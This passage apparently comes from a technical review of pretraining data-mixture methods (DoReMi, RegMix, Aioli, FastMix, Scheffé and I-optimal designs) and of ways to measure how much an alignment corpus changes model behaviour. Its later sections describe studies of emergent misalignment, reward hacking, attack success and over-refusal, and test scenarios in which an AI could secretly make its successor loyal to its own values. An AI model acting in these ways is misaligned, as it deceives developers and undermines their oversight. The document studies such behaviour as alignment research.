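| DoReMi, rescaled | 74% | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 46.8 | 41.1 ± 0.3 |
| Pile-CC only | 100% | 0 | 46.8 | 41.2 ± 0.3 |
| RegMix | 87% | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 47.3 | 41.5 ± 0.2 |

The three mixtures with a lot of web text clearly beat the default, but they differ by only 0.1 to 0.4 points on the nine tests, which is comparable to the spread across runs. The comparison is also a little unfair to DoReMi, because Liu and colleagues rescaled its published shares for 22 domains to the 17 they had. They acknowledge that this may have lowered its performance somewhat.

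RegMix's claim to match or exceed DoReMi with 10% of the computation relies on two compute estimates that both look too low. The estimate for RegMix is right only if each proxy model has about a million parameters, but the output layer, which assigns probabilities to the 50,432 possible tokens, adds another 13 million. DoReMi's published search trained two 280-million-parameter models on about 105 billion tokens each, which takes about 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations at the usual six per parameter per token. Each estimate is low by a factor of about ten, so the ratio between them may still be roughly right.

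Liu and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on up to 100 billion tokens. At that size, RegMix's mixture still did better than the Pile's default on most tests throughout. They compared only these two mixtures, so it is unclear whether RegMix would also still beat DoReMi or plain web text.

### The right law with the wrong constants

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, found a common structure behind several of these methods. They show that DoReMi, the exponential law of Ye and colleagues, and two further methods called Skill-It and DoGE all amount to minimising the average loss over domains under some assumed law. For the methods that change the weights during training, the law is linear. Up to a scaling factor, it is

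next loss on i = current loss on i − (Aᵢ₁h₁ + Aᵢ₂h₂ + … + Aᵢₘhₘ),

where Aᵢⱼ is the amount by which a round of training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. What distinguishes the methods is mostly the numbers they use for A. Skill-It derives them from separate runs on each domain, and DoGE from the gradients, which are the directions in which each domain pushes the model's parameters. In DoReMi, Aᵢᵢ is the excess loss on domain i and every other entry is zero, as if training on a domain helped with that domain only.

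To find out whether the mixing law or the values of A were at fault, Chen and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on many mixtures and fitted both types of law to the results. Both fitted well, with an average R² of 0.99 for the exponential law and 0.95 for the linear one. But the values of A that the methods used were often far from the best-fitting values. Methods with values closer to the best fit tended to produce better mixtures, although closeness explained only about half of the variation in performance.

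A method can use a linear law of the correct form and still recommend a bad mixture if it sets the cross-effects to zero. Suppose the linear law holds exactly, and a round of training on web text lowers the loss on web text by 0.04 and the loss on encyclopedias by 0.03. A round on encyclopedias lowers the loss on encyclopedias by 0.05 and does nothing for web text. Web text is the better choice for the average loss, because it lowers the total by 0.07 rather than 0.05. A method that ignores the cross-effects compares 0.04 with 0.05 and adds encyclopedias instead.

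Too few runs can cause the same trouble. On all seven domains of SlimPajama, Chen and colleagues allowed the exponential law ten full-length runs, just two more than the minimum needed to determine its constants. Its mixture led to a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 28.1, worse than the 26.4 for equal shares. Run length also matters. When the whole search had to fit into half the computation of one full run, the law's mixture led to a perplexity of 37.7. The constants may have fit the short runs well but not held for the much longer final run.

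Equal shares, or stratified sampling, were the baseline throughout, and no earlier method beat them on all six combinations of domains. Skill-It beat them on five, the exponential law on four, DoReMi on three and DoGE on one. DoReMi's worst result was a perplexity of 48.5, against 41.6 for equal shares. These results don't show that equal shares are a good mixture for a large model, because the models were small and most runs lasted only about 80 million tokens. The score also favoured equal shares by giving each domain the same weight in the average, whereas DoReMi aims to improve the worst domain. Still, a developer who doesn't test equal shares can't tell whether the search was worth the compute. In their survey, Chen and colleagues also describe equal and proportional shares as strong baselines that perform robustly across setups.

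Aioli is also the name of a method that estimates A during the target run. At the start of each round, training alternates between short stretches that are each dominated by one domain, and the method estimates the entries of A from the resulting changes in loss. The rest of the round uses the updated shares. The method needs no proxy runs, and it beat equal shares in all six cases, lowering perplexity by 0.27 points on average.

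### Faster searches and changing mixtures

RegMix uses only the final loss on each proxy's loss curve. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains the regression to predict the next loss on the curve from the current step, the current loss and the mixture, which makes it possible to choose a new mixture several times during the target run. The offline version computes the full schedule in advance, feeding each predicted loss into the next prediction. The online version measures the target model's actual loss at each switch and rescales it to the level of the small proxies.

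The experiments used RegMix's setup, with a 1-billion-parameter target model and 25 billion tokens of the Pile. With five mixture switches and 512 proxies, the online version averaged 48.4 on 13 tests, compared with 47.4 for RegMix and 47.1 for DoReMi. With only 128 proxies, it reached 48.2. The gain is about as large as RegMix's lead over the simpler alternatives, and it held in all 26 variants tested. One weakness is that every proxy kept the same mixture for its whole run. The regression was therefore fitted to data with no switches, and the method has to assume that a model's current loss sufficiently summarizes its earlier training.

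*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cut the search to a single proxy model. As in DoReMi, batches draw equally on all domains and a weight multiplies each domain's loss, but FastMix updates the weights using the gradient of a validation loss. At regular intervals, it raises a domain's weight if that domain's data pushes the parameters in a direction that would lower the validation loss, and reduces the weight if the data pushes them the opposite way. A small penalty discourages mixtures that depend on very few domains.

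Tan and colleagues report that the search took 1.3 GPU-hours, 550 times less than RegMix, which implies roughly 700 GPU-hours for RegMix. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2 on 14 tests, the best of the methods they compared. The main compromise is that each update accounts for the effect of only one training step. They defend this on practical grounds, saying that there is no simple formula for the effect of more steps and that the approximations are often unstable. A domain that helps only after long training could easily get too little weight.

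### An alignment corpus as input

In their survey, Chen and colleagues suggest that a mixture with too much narrow or biased text may make later safety training harder. If so, developers have a reason to consider the model's behaviour when they choose a mixture, but neither DoReMi nor RegMix was designed to do that. Xie and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did not test an alignment corpus, so the analysis below is inferred from how their methods work.

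DoReMi's objective includes only excess loss, with no behavioural goal, so the weight of an alignment corpus would depend on how learnable its text is. Synthetic documents written to a few templates are easy to predict. Once the proxy model matches the reference model's loss on them, their excess loss is near zero, and their weight shrinks as long as other domains still have some excess loss. The closest case in the Pile is probably DM Mathematics, a set of machine-generated exercises, whose share fell from 2.0% to 0.2%. A more varied corpus might get more weight. DoReMi raised the share of some very small domains, including philosophy papers, which went from 0.3% to 2.7%.

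The resulting share of alignment data would also depend partly on how much of it the developer included in the reference model's training. If the reference model has never trained on alignment documents, its loss on them is high. The proxy's loss soon falls below it, so the excess loss is negative, the update counts it as zero, and the weight falls. If the reference model has trained on many alignment documents, its loss on them is low, and the weight rises because the proxy's loss stays higher.

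Repetition also distorts the result. Xie and colleagues train the proxy for as many steps as the target run and sample equally from all domains in each batch. With 23 domains and a trillion tokens, the proxy would make about 109 passes through a corpus of 400 million tokens, though the corpus's weight scales down the effect of each pass. DoReMi measures excess loss on these same training documents. If the proxy begins to memorise them, the excess loss disappears and the corpus's weight drops for a reason unrelated to the target run.

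FastMix at least lets the developer choose the validation loss, but that loss must have a gradient. The rate of misaligned choices has none, because each choice is either one option or the other. The developer could instead use the difference between the two options' log-probabilities, which has a gradient. FastMix would then favour documents that shift this difference within one training step, and stories and essays probably don't affect a model's behaviour so directly.

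RegMix is more flexible because its regression needs only one number per proxy, and that number could just as well be the rate of misaligned choices on Tice and colleagues' scenarios. The first obstacle is sampling enough mixtures with a meaningful share of alignment data. A 400-million-token alignment corpus makes up 0.04% of a trillion-token pool, so its Dirichlet parameter would be at most 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. At that value, only about 1% of the draws, or about five of the 512 proxies, would give the corpus a share above 0.1%, and lower values of the parameter would produce even fewer. The other proxies would train on practically no alignment data.

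Liu and colleagues' results show how this affects a small domain. Their final mixture contains 0.2% Enron emails, but the emails' share rounds to zero in at least 56 of their 64 large-model mixtures. If the proxies' mixtures were similar, the regression had almost no data on the emails, and the 0.2% is probably an accident of which random candidates were averaged into the final mixture. According to the linear regression, philosophy papers also lower the loss on all other domains, yet their share of the final mixture is 0.0%. A developer can avoid the sampling problem by raising the parameter for the alignment corpus or setting its share by hand.

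The small size of the proxies is a harder problem. Liu and colleagues left the MMLU knowledge test out of their analysis because even their 1-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on it. A two-layer model with a thousandth as many parameters almost certainly can't follow a scenario well enough to choose between two courses of action. It would still pick one each time, perhaps because that option is shorter or uses more common words. The rate of such choices might even vary systematically with the mixture, and LightGBM would fit the pattern without any sign that it is meaningless for a large model. The rank correlation of 0.97 doesn't address this problem, since it concerns loss on web text.

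Larger proxies would help, but RegMix would then lose its main advantage. At the price of Tice and colleagues' runs, 512 proxies would cost around $20 million. Twenty runs would be far cheaper, but even a linear model over 18 domains has 18 constants, which leaves almost no data for estimating the noise. With twenty runs, a developer could vary the alignment share and perhaps one or two others, but would have to hold the remaining domains in fixed proportion to each other.

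## Choosing which mixtures to train

RegMix drew its 512 mixtures at random. Random draws are easy to make, but they can leave parts of the simplex nearly empty, and every run uses compute whether or not it adds information. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s because makers of alloys, drugs and food also have to choose which blends to test.

NIST's *What is a mixture design?*, part of its statistics handbook, defines a mixture experiment as one whose factors are the proportions of a blend. Its example is stainless steel, whose strength depends on the proportions of iron, copper, nickel and chromium. Mao and Du treat a data sweep as a mixture experiment in which domains are the ingredients, proxy runs are the test batches, and loss is the measured property.

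### Scheffé's two models

The standard equations for such experiments come from the statistician Henry Scheffé, who published them in 1958. For shares h₁ to hₘ, his first-order model of an outcome Y is

E(Y) = β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ + … + βₘhₘ,

where E(Y) is the expected outcome. If Y is a loss, β₁ is the predicted loss of a model trained on domain 1 alone.

Unlike an ordinary regression, the model has no intercept, because the shares sum to one. If it had one, you could raise the intercept by 1 and lower every β by 1 without changing any prediction, so the data could not determine the intercept's value.

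The second-order model adds a term for each pair of domains:

E(Y) = Σ βᵢhᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ, with the second sum over all pairs i < j.

The interaction coefficient βᵢⱼ describes how far the loss from a blend of two domains departs from the weighted average of the losses from training on each domain alone. For example, if training on A alone gives a loss of 4.0, training on B alone gives 5.0, and their interaction coefficient is −2, then the average for an even blend is 4.5. The interaction adds −2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the predicted loss is 4.0. A negative coefficient means the blend has a lower loss than the average. The departure at an even blend is always a quarter of the coefficient, and it shrinks quickly as the blend becomes lopsided, to about −0.02 in this example with 99% A and 1% B.

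### Interactions in RegMix's runs

Mao and Du fitted both models to the public results of RegMix's 512 proxy runs. With 17 domains, the first-order model has 17 constants, and the second-order model adds 136 for interactions between pairs of domains. An F-test divides the squared error removed per added constant by the squared error remaining per degree of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the number of runs minus the number of constants, or 512 − 153 = 359. The ratio would be around 1 if the interactions were useless. It was 6.51, which corresponds to a 71% cut in the squared error.

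To find the interactions that mattered, Mao and Du refitted the second-order model with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. All 17 first-order terms remained, along with 63 interactions, 51 of them negative. The four largest coefficients all paired Pile-CC, the sample of general web pages, with another domain: scientific papers from arXiv (−2.62), biomedical articles (−2.36), court opinions (−2.31) and code from GitHub (−2.24). Mao and Du conclude that such domains look weak on their own but complement web text. The positive interactions were smaller, the largest being +1.62 between machine-generated mathematics and biomedical abstracts. Mao and Du suggest that such pairs overlap or compete.

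Diminishing returns to web text may explain at least part of the pattern. The response is presumably the loss on Pile-CC, which RegMix set out to minimise. Suppose that loss depended only on the Pile-CC share p, with diminishing returns, as in 7 − 4p + 2p². Because the shares sum to one, p² equals p minus the products of p with every other share. The fitted model would therefore show an interaction of −2 between Pile-CC and every other domain, even though none of the other domains helps. In *Methods for Assessing Curvature and Interaction in Mixture Experiments*, Piepel, Hicks and colleagues (2002) give this partial confounding as the reason statisticians traditionally avoided using both squared and interaction terms for mixtures. The seven strongest interactions with Pile-CC lie between −2.62 and −1.78, so much of the apparent complementarity may come from this effect. The differences between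 partner domains would still be informative.

The first-order coefficients need similar care, and Mao and Du warn against reading them as the results of training on a pure domain. Enron emails have the lowest coefficient, but this is weak evidence that corporate email is the best domain to train on alone, because few of RegMix's mixtures contained a noticeable share of these emails.

Whatever the coefficients mean, the fitted surface ranks mixtures well. Mao and Du fitted three models to the 1-million-parameter proxies and compared their predicted rankings with actual results at three sizes. The numbers are rank correlations:

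| Fitted model | 1 million parameters, 256 mixtures | 60 million, 256 mixtures | 1 billion, 64 mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Scheffé | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.879 |
| Second-order Scheffé, penalised | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.975 |
| LightGBM | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.962 |

LightGBM, the tree-based regression that RegMix uses, is clearly better than the second-order model at the two smaller sizes. Mao and Du call the two comparable at 1 billion parameters, because the 95% intervals are 0.949 to 0.985 for the second-order model and 0.913 to 0.982 for LightGBM. At that size, the second-order model ordered 93.7% of the pairs of mixtures correctly, compared with 92.7% for LightGBM and 86.4% for the first-order model.

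### I-optimal designs

A design is the list of mixtures to train. An I-optimal design minimizes the average variance of the predictions over the region of interest, while a D-optimal design is chosen to estimate the model's coefficients precisely. Experimenters usually want to predict the results of untried mixtures and find the best one, so Goos, Jones and Syafitri, in *I-optimal design of mixture experiments*, are surprised that there is so little research on I-optimality for mixtures.

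For a mixture h, let f(h) be the list of terms in the fitted model, such as h₁, h₂ and h₁h₂. Let Z be the table with one row of these terms for each planned run, M = ZᵀZ, and σ² the variance between repeated runs on the same mixture. Then

variance of the prediction at h = σ² · f(h)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(h), and its average over the region = σ² · tr(M⁻¹W),

where W is the average of f(h)f(h)ᵀ over the region and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Apart from σ², which is the same for every design, nothing here depends on a training result. A developer can therefore compare designs before training a single model.

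Runs on widely spaced mixtures determine a first-order model more precisely, provided that the true relationship is linear over the whole range. For example, fitting the model to two runs on pure web text and two on pure code gives an average prediction variance of σ²/3 over all blends of the two, where σ² is the noise variance of a single run. With two runs at 40% code and two at 60%, the average is 7σ²/3, seven times as much, because small errors at two nearby points can change the slope of the fitted line a lot.

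To avoid assuming in advance whether interactions matter, Mao and Du used a design criterion that averages the logarithm of the prediction variance under the first-order and second-order models. For 512 runs, the resulting design sets most shares to zero and the rest mainly near 0.5 or 1. Runs on a single domain determine the first-order coefficients, and runs on equal blends of two domains determine the interactions. Random Dirichlet designs of the same size were 7 to 8% as efficient, with an average prediction variance about 13 times as high.

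The practical saving was much smaller. Mao and Du treated their fitted second-order surface as the truth, simulated noisy losses for optimal designs of different sizes, refitted the model each time and used it to rank the 64 large-model mixtures. With roughly 350 runs, the ranking was as good as with RegMix's original 512. They put the saving at about 25%, although going from 512 runs to 350 is a cut of nearly a third. One likely reason the saving wasn't larger is that the 64 test mixtures resemble the random mixtures RegMix trained on, and the original design is strongest on mixtures like those.

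Mao and Du did not train any models on the optimal mixtures. The quadratic surface is also correct by construction in their simulation, and they acknowledge that it could be too restrictive if real training has thresholds or sharp local irregularities. Their evidence comes from a single dataset, and their designs assume that a developer can train on any mixture at the same cost.

Evidence from outside language modelling suggests that the best design depends heavily on the shape of the response surface. *A Sphericity Filter for Space-Filling Designs in Noisy Experiments* (Karl, 2026) compares I-optimal designs with evenly spread ones in simulations with two to four freely adjustable factors. When the true surface and the fitted model were both quadratic, the I-optimal designs reduced prediction error by 23%. When the surface was more complicated and the fitted model was flexible, they increased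 it by 57%. A developer who knows little about how a response behaves should probably spread some runs through the interior, even though they look wasteful under the assumed model.

### An ingredient capped at 2%

If an alignment corpus were added as an 18th domain, Mao and Du's approach would probably include some runs trained only on alignment documents and others in which they make up half the data. No one would choose such a mixture for a language model, and the results would be of little use for estimating the effect of a 1% share. The developer could instead cap the share at 2%.

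Interaction terms have almost no effect on the loss when one of the shares is very small. The largest coefficient in the RegMix refit, −2.62, changes the loss by 0.66 in a 50/50 blend. At shares of 1% and 60%, it changes the loss by 2.62 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.016. That is within the range of prediction errors that Ye and colleagues report for their exponential law, so even an interaction this strong could go unnoticed.

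Mixture experiments in other fields often cap ingredients. Minitab's *When are upper and lower bounds necessary in a mixtures design?* gives the example of a cake mixture with no more than 5% baking powder. The usual approach is to list the limits on every ingredient and confine the design to the region they allow. When ingredients have both minimums and maximums, TIBCO's *Mixture Designs for Components with Upper and Lower Bound Restrictions* advises finding the corners and centres of that region and choosing the runs from those points.

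With three ordinary domains and an alignment corpus, the possible mixtures form a tetrahedron. The cap on the alignment share leaves a thin slice along one face, with about 6% of the volume. *Additional Mixture Design Topics*, a manual for Stat-Ease's statistics software, calls such a region a "sliver" with very poor design properties and says the typical cause is a powerful catalyst.

Testing alignment data over a narrow range mostly makes the coefficients less precise. Suppose a developer makes half the runs with no alignment data and half with 2%, then fits a straight line. The line predicts the loss at 2% quite well, but the Scheffé coefficient is its value at 100%, where the variance is 49² + 50², or about 4,900, times as large. In Karl's work on drug-carrying fat particles, one ingredient was restricted to 1–5% of the lipids. The variance of its coefficient was 1.10 million times the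 noise variance, even in a design that was I-optimal for the allowed region. For an ingredient that could range from 10 to 60%, it was 10.5 times the noise variance.

Choosing runs to make such coefficients precise is therefore a mistake. Karl also tested A-optimal designs, which minimise the summed variance of all coefficients. Across seven constrained mixtures, their average prediction variance within the allowed region was 1.3 to 3.4 times that of I-optimal designs. For an alignment corpus, the developer should compute W over mixtures with at most 2% alignment data and not interpret the corpus's coefficient.

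### Pseudo-components

Another classical remedy is to rescale the shares. If Lᵢ is the minimum share of domain i, its pseudo-component is

zᵢ = (hᵢ − Lᵢ) / (1 − L₁ − L₂ − … − Lₘ).

Stat-Ease illustrates pseudo-components with a nut mix that must contain at least 50% peanuts, 15% pecans and 5% cashews. These minimums leave 30% of the mix free to vary, so a mix with 60% peanuts has a peanut pseudo-component of (60 − 50)/30, or one third. The pseudo-components sum to one, as the original proportions do, and rescaling usually reduces the correlations between fitted coefficients.

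Converting shares to pseudo-components helps less with an alignment corpus. If web text must supply at least 65% of the tokens, code 15% and mathematics 5%, then 15% is left to allocate. An alignment share of 2% becomes a pseudo-component of 2/15, or 0.13, so a range of 0 to 2% still covers only a small part of the scale. For that range to fill the scale, the other domains' minimums would have to add up to 98%, which would leave those domains almost no room to vary.

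A developer can instead describe each mixture in two parts: the alignment share a, which varies from 0 to 2%, and the mix of the remaining domains, whose shares are rescaled to sum to 1. For example, the rescaled share of web text is its share of the full mixture divided by 1 − a. Statisticians treat oven temperature or mixing time the same way in experiments that also vary a recipe. This gives the effect of alignment data its own term in the model, so the developer doesn't have to derive it from a coefficient for a pure alignment corpus.

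### Cox's direction

A design also has to specify which domains shrink to make room for the alignment data. In Cox's direction, the alignment share changes while the other domains keep their ratios to each other. Minitab's *Cox's and Piepel's component directions through the design space* contrasts this with Piepel's direction, which applies the same rule to pseudo-components, so that each domain shrinks in proportion to its share above its minimum. *Mixture Experiment Alternatives to the Slack Variable Approach* (2009) discusses a third option, in which a single domain, the slack variable, absorbs the whole change.

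Here is what happens to a blend of 70% web text, 20% code and 10% mathematics when 2% alignment data enters, with the minimums from above:

| What gives way | Web text | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains, keeping their ratios (Cox) | 68.6% | 19.6% | 9.8% |
| All domains, by their share above the minimum (Piepel) | 69.3% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Mathematics alone (slack variable) | 70.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |

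Using mathematics as the slack variable removes a fifth of the mathematical text from training. Cox's direction avoids such a large cut to any one domain, so it is the natural default for a small corpus.

*A Component Slope Linear Model for Mixture Experiments* (Piepel, 2007) rewrites the first-order Scheffé model so that each coefficient is a slope along Cox's direction, starting from a reference mixture that the experimenter chooses. For an alignment corpus, the slope is the change in the outcome per percentage point of alignment data added to the developer's usual recipe. This is more useful than the Scheffé coefficient, which is a prediction for a model trained on alignment documents alone. The slope applies only to that recipe, so another lab with much more code in its mixture might find a different one.

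### When the total amount matters

All the models so far assume that only proportions matter. Piepel and Cornell distinguish experiments where this holds from mixture-amount experiments, in which the total also varies and may affect the result. Hasan and Ahmed (2024), in *Order of Addition in Mixture-Amount Experiments*, retell an example from the 1950s. An experimenter gave ten blends of three hormones, each at three total doses, to 30 groups of 12 mice. Testing the blends at only one dose could not have shown whether the best blend depended on the dose.

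In the simplest mixture-amount model, each Scheffé coefficient changes with the total T:

E(Y) = Σ (γᵢ + δᵢT) · hᵢ.

A related form uses the amounts themselves, aᵢ = hᵢT:

E(Y) = α₀ + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₘaₘ.

The intercept returns here because the amounts no longer have to sum to a fixed number.

For a language model, the total is the token budget, T. If every proxy run has the same budget, the alignment corpus's share and its token count always rise together, so their effects can't be separated. Adding a second budget helps, because a run twice as long with half the share contains the same number of alignment tokens. The second budget needs its own runs without alignment data, because longer training changes the model even without that data. It also doubles the number of constants in the first-order model, from four to eight with four domains. Loss falls more and more slowly as training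 continues, so a straight line in T fits it poorly, and the logarithm of T would probably fit better. Mao and Du propose a similar extension for future work, adding the token budget or model size as a variable.

### A design with fifteen runs

A developer who keeps the budget fixed can learn a fair amount from a small design. This hand-built design has three ordinary domains and alignment data at 0, 1 or 2% of the mixture. When alignment data is added, the ordinary domains keep the same ratios to one another, as in Cox's direction.

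| Web text | Code | Mathematics | Alignment | Runs with different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 1 |
| 78.4% | 14.7% | 4.9% | 2% | 1 |
| 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 1 |
| 63.7% | 29.4% | 4.9% | 2% | 1 |
| 65.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 1 |
| 63.7% | 14.7% | 19.6% | 2% | 1 |
| 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 3 |
| 69.3% | 19.8% | 9.9% | 1% | 3 |
| 68.6% | 19.6% | 9.8% | 2% | 3 |

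The first six rows cover the corners of the region that the minimums allow, each with and without alignment data. The last three rows are at the centre of that region. They are used to estimate σ, the spread between runs that differ only in their random seed, and to check whether the first percentage point of alignment data has a larger effect than the second.

Six runs have no alignment data and six have 2%, so the standard error of the average difference between them is σ · √(1/6 + 1/6), or 0.58σ. An effect of about 1.2σ, roughly two standard errors, would be barely distinguishable from noise. The difference at any one corner has a standard error of 1.4σ, so the design can detect only large changes in the effect across ordinary mixtures. Developers who have already settled on their ordinary mixture should drop the corners and do all fifteen runs at the centre.

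In *I-optimal mixture designs* (2013), Goos, Jones and Syafitri found that the prediction variance of D-optimal designs depended very strongly on which mixtures the experimenter repeated. Repeating the centre mixture is sensible here because it is closest to the recipe the developer is likely to use. Each new seed should change the initial parameters and the order of the documents. If the proxy trains on only part of the alignment corpus, the seed should also change which part, since otherwise σ leaves out the variation due to which documents are drawn.

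Three levels are enough to fit a gentle curve but not a jump close to zero. Minitab's *Models, the terms that they fit, and the type of blending* gives the example of lemonade, whose flavour ratings change sharply as the sweetener runs out. It suggests an inverse term, 1/h, which is undefined at a share of zero, so the control runs would need a small constant added to h. A developer who suspects that the first few documents produce most of the effect should also lower the middle level, perhaps from 1% to 0.2%.

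## Measuring behaviour instead of loss

The developer has to decide what to measure on the model from each of the fifteen runs in that design. Loss on held-out alignment documents is unsuitable, because a model can predict such documents well without behaving the way they describe.

### Predicting text and acting on it

Tice and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a commercial model, on their two-choice scenarios. It picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The same model can predict aligned and misaligned behaviour almost perfectly, so a low loss on descriptions of either wouldn't show how the model itself will act.

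Loss is also an average over every token in a document, and few of those tokens depend on how an AI behaves. Suppose one token in 200 in a story depends on whether the AI character takes the aligned option, and training raises the probability of the aligned continuation from 50% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, but the average loss falls by only 0.003. A mixing law would miss a change that small, even though it could be the entire effect the developer wants.

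*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents meant to stop reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) from spreading into wider misalignment. But misalignment was above the baseline whether the documents made up 50%, 10% or 1% of the mix, and it was slightly higher at 10% and 1% than at 50%.

Some evidence suggests that loss can track behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Across different learning schedules, the logarithm of the training loss correlated with alignment scores, with a coefficient as high as 0.862 on 320 questions about harmfulness. But the training data in such experiments usually consists of an assistant's bad answers, so learning to predict it is close to learning to behave that way. Documents that describe AI systems in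 the third person are further removed from the model's own conduct.

### Rates of choices, attacks and refusals

The alternative is to measure how often the model behaves in a given way. One such measure is Tice and colleagues' rate of misaligned choices, which works on base models that can handle multiple-choice questions. For assistants, researchers often use the attack success rate, the fraction of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so they usually also report the over-refusal rate, the fraction of harmless requests that the model turns down.

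*DataRx* (2026) measured attack success and over-refusal while varying the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Lower attack success generally came with more over-refusal. In some cases, adding even more safety data made attacks succeed more often, possibly because the models overfitted to examples that covered too narrow a range of risks.

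*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Portuguese-language model, varied the share of general data in safety fine-tuning from 10% to 60%. Safety held steady up to a 30% share and declined from 40%, while over-refusal fell until 50% and rose at 60%, so no single share was best on both measures. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) explored the same trade-off with a grid of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples meant to reduce over-refusal, and settled on 1,200 of each.

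All three experiments used example conversations in fine-tuning, where doses are large and directly affect the assistant's answers. They still show that a measure of behaviour can change direction as the dose grows, which the loss on a domain rarely does as that domain's share rises.

### Curves with a floor and a ceiling

A rate must stay between 0% and 100%, but a straight line can cross either limit. If the first percentage point of alignment data cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, a line would predict −27% at a share of 2%. The exponential law of Ye and colleagues has a lower bound but no upper bound, so it can predict more than 100% for a rate that rises with the share.

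Statisticians usually fit a logistic curve to rates:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·h))).

Here p is the rate and h is the share. The log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) equal a + b·h, where a sets the rate at a share of zero and b sets how quickly the rate changes as the share grows. The shares of other domains can be added as further terms.

Pharmacologists often use a Hill function, which has an adjustable floor and ceiling:

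p(h) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) · hⁿ / (Kⁿ + hⁿ).

The rate starts at p₀ and approaches p₁ at high doses. K is the dose that produces half the effect, and n determines the steepness. With n = 1, the first bit of data has the largest effect. With a large n, the rate barely changes until the dose gets close to K, then changes quickly.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured a dose series that shows both shapes. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He then tested whether the model would decline resources or access beyond what its task needed. He ran the test with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned on and off.

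| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Drop in aligned answers, reasoning off | Drop in aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 15.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 75% | 30.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 90% | 36.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 100% | 42.9 points | 12.1 points |

With reasoning off, about 15% of answers were non-aligned to begin with. A logistic curve with a = −1.8 and b = 2.15 (h running from 0 to 1) comes within 3 percentage points of every rate in the series. With reasoning on, a logistic curve through the two end points would put the rate of non-aligned answers at 11% for the 75% dose, but the measured rate was about 5%. A Hill function with a large n would fit that series better. Both columns come from the same fine-tuned weights, so the shape of the curve depends on how the developer tests the model as well as on the data.

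It also depends on how the developer defines the dose. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned a model on subsets of a harmful dataset. Training on 1% of the data caused little misalignment, but training on 5% caused roughly as much as training on the full set. This curve is much steeper than Kaplan's, perhaps because the smaller subsets only contained fewer harmful examples, while Kaplan replaced harmful answers with correct ones that may have counteracted the rest. The choice of documents also mattered. Removing the most influential 20% of the data lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

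Neither the logistic curve nor the Hill function can change direction, so neither could describe over-refusal in the Manacá experiment. Adding a term in h² to the log-odds lets the curve change direction once, but requires estimating another constant.

### Noise from questions and noise from training

If a model answers n independent questions and shows a behaviour at a true rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The Manacá developers guided their early iterations with 16 safety prompts and used 218 in their final test. At a true rate of 90%, the standard error is 7.5 percentage points with 16 prompts and 2.0 points with 218.

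Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Kaplan's test of self-interest has 180 prompts, but they are six paraphrases each of 30 questions, so he treats the 30 questions as the units of analysis. The smallest change he could detect 80% of the time was about 3 points with reasoning on and about 8 points with reasoning off, when the answers varied more. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions.

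Tice and colleagues use 2,671 questions based on articles. If the questions were independent, the standard error at a rate of 45% would be about 1 point. But the questions come from only 136 documents, about 20 from each. If answers to questions from the same document had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 1.6 points.

More questions can't remove the variation between training runs. Let τ be the spread in the true rate between runs that differ only in their random seed. For the average of r runs,

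standard error = √((τ² + p(1 − p)/n) / r).

Suppose τ is 3 points and the error from the questions is 1 point. A single run then has a standard error of 3.2 points. Using ten times as many questions would reduce it only to 3.0, while averaging in two more runs would reduce it to 1.8. Developers will be tempted to add questions instead of runs because questions cost far less.

τ is unknown for pretraining on alignment documents. In fine-tuning it seems to be small. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) ran 16 experimental settings with three seeds each on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the standard deviation of attack success averaged 0.54 points. Kaplan's two fine-tunes on entirely harmful data gave drops of 12.1 and 12.4 points. In both cases, every repeat started from the same pretrained model. Pretraining from scratch also varies the initial parameters and the order of all the data,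 so τ could well be larger there.

### The alignment pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether about 1% of the pretraining data can change a model's propensity. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios for the test from texts on AI safety: 2,671 from blog posts, essays, podcasts and a long forecast, and 1,503 from a textbook. In one, the model has to design its successor, and can make it either follow the developers' specification or only appear to follow it while being loyal to the model's own values.

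For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents imitate research papers, news reports, textbook chapters and science fiction, and explain why the AI avoided the alternative. The textbook questions have no such documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

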